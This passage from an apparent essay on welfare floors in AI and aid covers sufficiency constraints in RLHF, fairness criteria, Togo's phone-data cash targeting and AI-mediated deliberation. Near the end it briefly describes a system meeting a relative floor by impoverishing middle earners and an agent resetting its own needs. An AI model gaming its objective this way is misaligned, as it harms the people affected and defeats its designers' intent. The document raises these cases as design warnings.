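They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. When preferences were pooled in the usual way, some people did worse than they would have with random choices. With the floor, nobody fell below it, but average welfare declined as the floor rose, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences lowered the welfare of others. These results were calculated from fitted preferences, so they don't show how a deployed chatbot would behave. The method keeps maximising total welfare once everyone has reached the floor, so in Casal's terms it accepts the positive thesis of sufficiency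 and rejects the negative one.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) makes responses as helpful as possible while requiring a minimum score for harmlessness. This sets a floor for the quality of answers, but that floor may have little to do with whether the people reading them have enough to live on.

Comparisons between responses can't reveal an absolute level of welfare. Someone choosing between options worth 10 and 8 to them would give the same answers if the options were worth 1 and −1, but only in the second case would an option fall below a floor of zero. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point this out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, which studies how to guarantee a protected group a minimum level of welfare. The designer has to take the zero point from somewhere else, or promise only that the group will do better than before by some amount. Their guarantee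 applies to the group's average welfare over all requests, so some responses can still harm the group.

Older work on fairness has a similar limitation. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) proposed that a decision rule, such as a bank's lending algorithm, is fair in the sufficiency sense if every group's expected welfare is above a threshold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates the criterion. If the threshold is 5, a group of two people with welfare of 2 and 12 passes because their average is 7, even though one of them is below the threshold. Similarly, a wife can be poor in a household whose income is above the poverty line. Hertweck and colleagues recommend looking first at how far individuals fall short, then at whether some groups bear more of the shortfall, which is a better order for protecting people.

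Other proposals concern what a floor should contain. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) draw on Sen and Nussbaum to argue that an AI system gives someone a meaningful benefit when it helps them pursue their life plans and well-being while upholding their basic rights. They set two necessary conditions for an interaction to be permissible and two sufficient conditions for it to be beneficial, and contrast this ideal with paternalism, deception and exploitation. Heitzig and Potham object that a system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply this approach, and that fundamental capabilities are hard to list.

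*Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022) called for "needs-aware" systems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argued for AI that "satisfices", or aims for good enough, and serves everyone's needs within the planet's limits. To build either kind of system, a programmer would still need a list of needs and a level for each.

### Choosing who gets aid in Togo

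Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when Covid lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no register of poor households, and its last census was from 2011. At first it paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, using the occupations listed in the voter register to identify them. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

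Researchers first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers about their living conditions and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The model scored other subscribers from their phone records, and the programme had enough money for the poorest 29%. Recipients got roughly $10 every two weeks, paid to their phones. According to GiveDirectly's *Innovations in Togo and the future of cash distribution* (2021), the programme reached 138,000 people.

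The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method would have missed.

| Method | Rural programme | Hypothetical national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
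| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test (a score based on household characteristics) | no data | 37% |

Machine learning was the best method available for the rural programme, but it still missed 53% of the target group. Each method selected as many people as there were in the target group, so 53% of the people machine learning selected were outside it. The rural figures are approximate because the phone survey didn't measure consumption, so Aiken and colleagues had to estimate poverty with a proxy means test that explained about 48% of the variation in consumption.

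Many people dropped out before the model could score them. The programme required voter registration, which about 87% of adults had. Roughly 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to enrol, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If these losses were independent of each other and of the model's errors, only about 12 in every 100 of the poorest adults would have received money. This estimate is rough because the same people often face several obstacles.

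Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so a programme can leave out far more women than men even if its algorithm treats phone users fairly. The model's accuracy also depended on recent data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of correct choices fell by 10 to 14%, which nearly cancelled the advantage over choosing by area.

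Better data would reduce these errors but would cost more. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, which uses data from Bangladesh and Togo, finds that proxy means tests are the most accurate method. Phone data are more cost-effective when the budget is small compared with the number of households to screen.

Novissi ranked people and made standard payments, so it didn't guarantee anyone a minimum. Guaranteeing one would require knowing how far below the floor each person was. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that if officials treat estimated gaps as exact, errors in the estimates lead directly to errors in the payments.

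The system would also have to check whether its help had worked. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of Novissi in which surveys showed that the payments improved food security and mental health, but estimates from phone data didn't show similar effects. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. In data from four countries, correlations between predicted and actual values were 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of possessions but only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Phone records can help to find people who have been poor for a long time, but they are a poor way to check whether someone has had enough to eat recently.

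### Could AI help to set the level?

Britain's Minimum Income Standard relies on groups that talk until they agree, and a forceful participant can sway them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a language model as a mediator. Members of small British groups privately wrote their opinions on a policy question. The model drafted statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and revised the top-ranked statement after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

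Giving opinions privately in writing might have helped the man in Bristol who fell silent after calling hair braiding a luxury. But agreeing on a general statement is easier than agreeing on how many coats a child needs, and a model's wording can influence a group just as a facilitator can. It would be useful to have AI-mediated and human-led groups separately draw up the same household budget and compare the totals.

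Researchers have also asked language models to answer surveys in place of people. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions about social groups as if it were Americans of various ages, races and political views. The average answers were close to those in a real survey, but they varied too little, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Newer models may do better, but they could at most predict which items the public will call necessities, and can't be used to find out whether a particular family is going without heating.

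### What a specification would have to state

Nobody has tested a complete specification of a welfare floor in a deployed AI system. The requirements below are inferences from the record of poverty lines and from the experiments above.

The designer first has to choose a measure, which should be something the system can observe but can't easily alter. Someone outside the system should check it by other means, such as the surveys used in Togo. The designer then has to define the floor in absolute terms, such as enough food to stay healthy, because people's preferences between options don't show how much is enough.

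Someone also needs the authority to set that level. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their floors give power to whoever chooses them, and leave open who that should be. The same authority would have to decide matters that a threshold doesn't settle, such as what to do when there isn't enough for everyone. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) also raises the question of whether to keep topping up someone who repeatedly squanders what they receive.

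The floor should apply to each person rather than to a household or group as a whole. This conflicts with privacy, because a system can't check each person's welfare without collecting information about them. The specification would have to limit what the system may collect, and allow for some errors as a result.

The probability also needs a stated time period. If the months are independent, a 95% chance of having enough each month gives only a 54% chance of having enough in all twelve months of a year. A floor for average annual consumption would be weaker still, because it would allow hungry months.

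Finally, designers have to specify how the floor changes and who may change it. A floor set at 60% of median income would be dangerous, because a system powerful enough to affect the whole economy could meet it by making people in the middle poorer. The system shouldn't be able to revise the floor, for the same reason that Metoyer's agent shouldn't have been able to reset its own needs.
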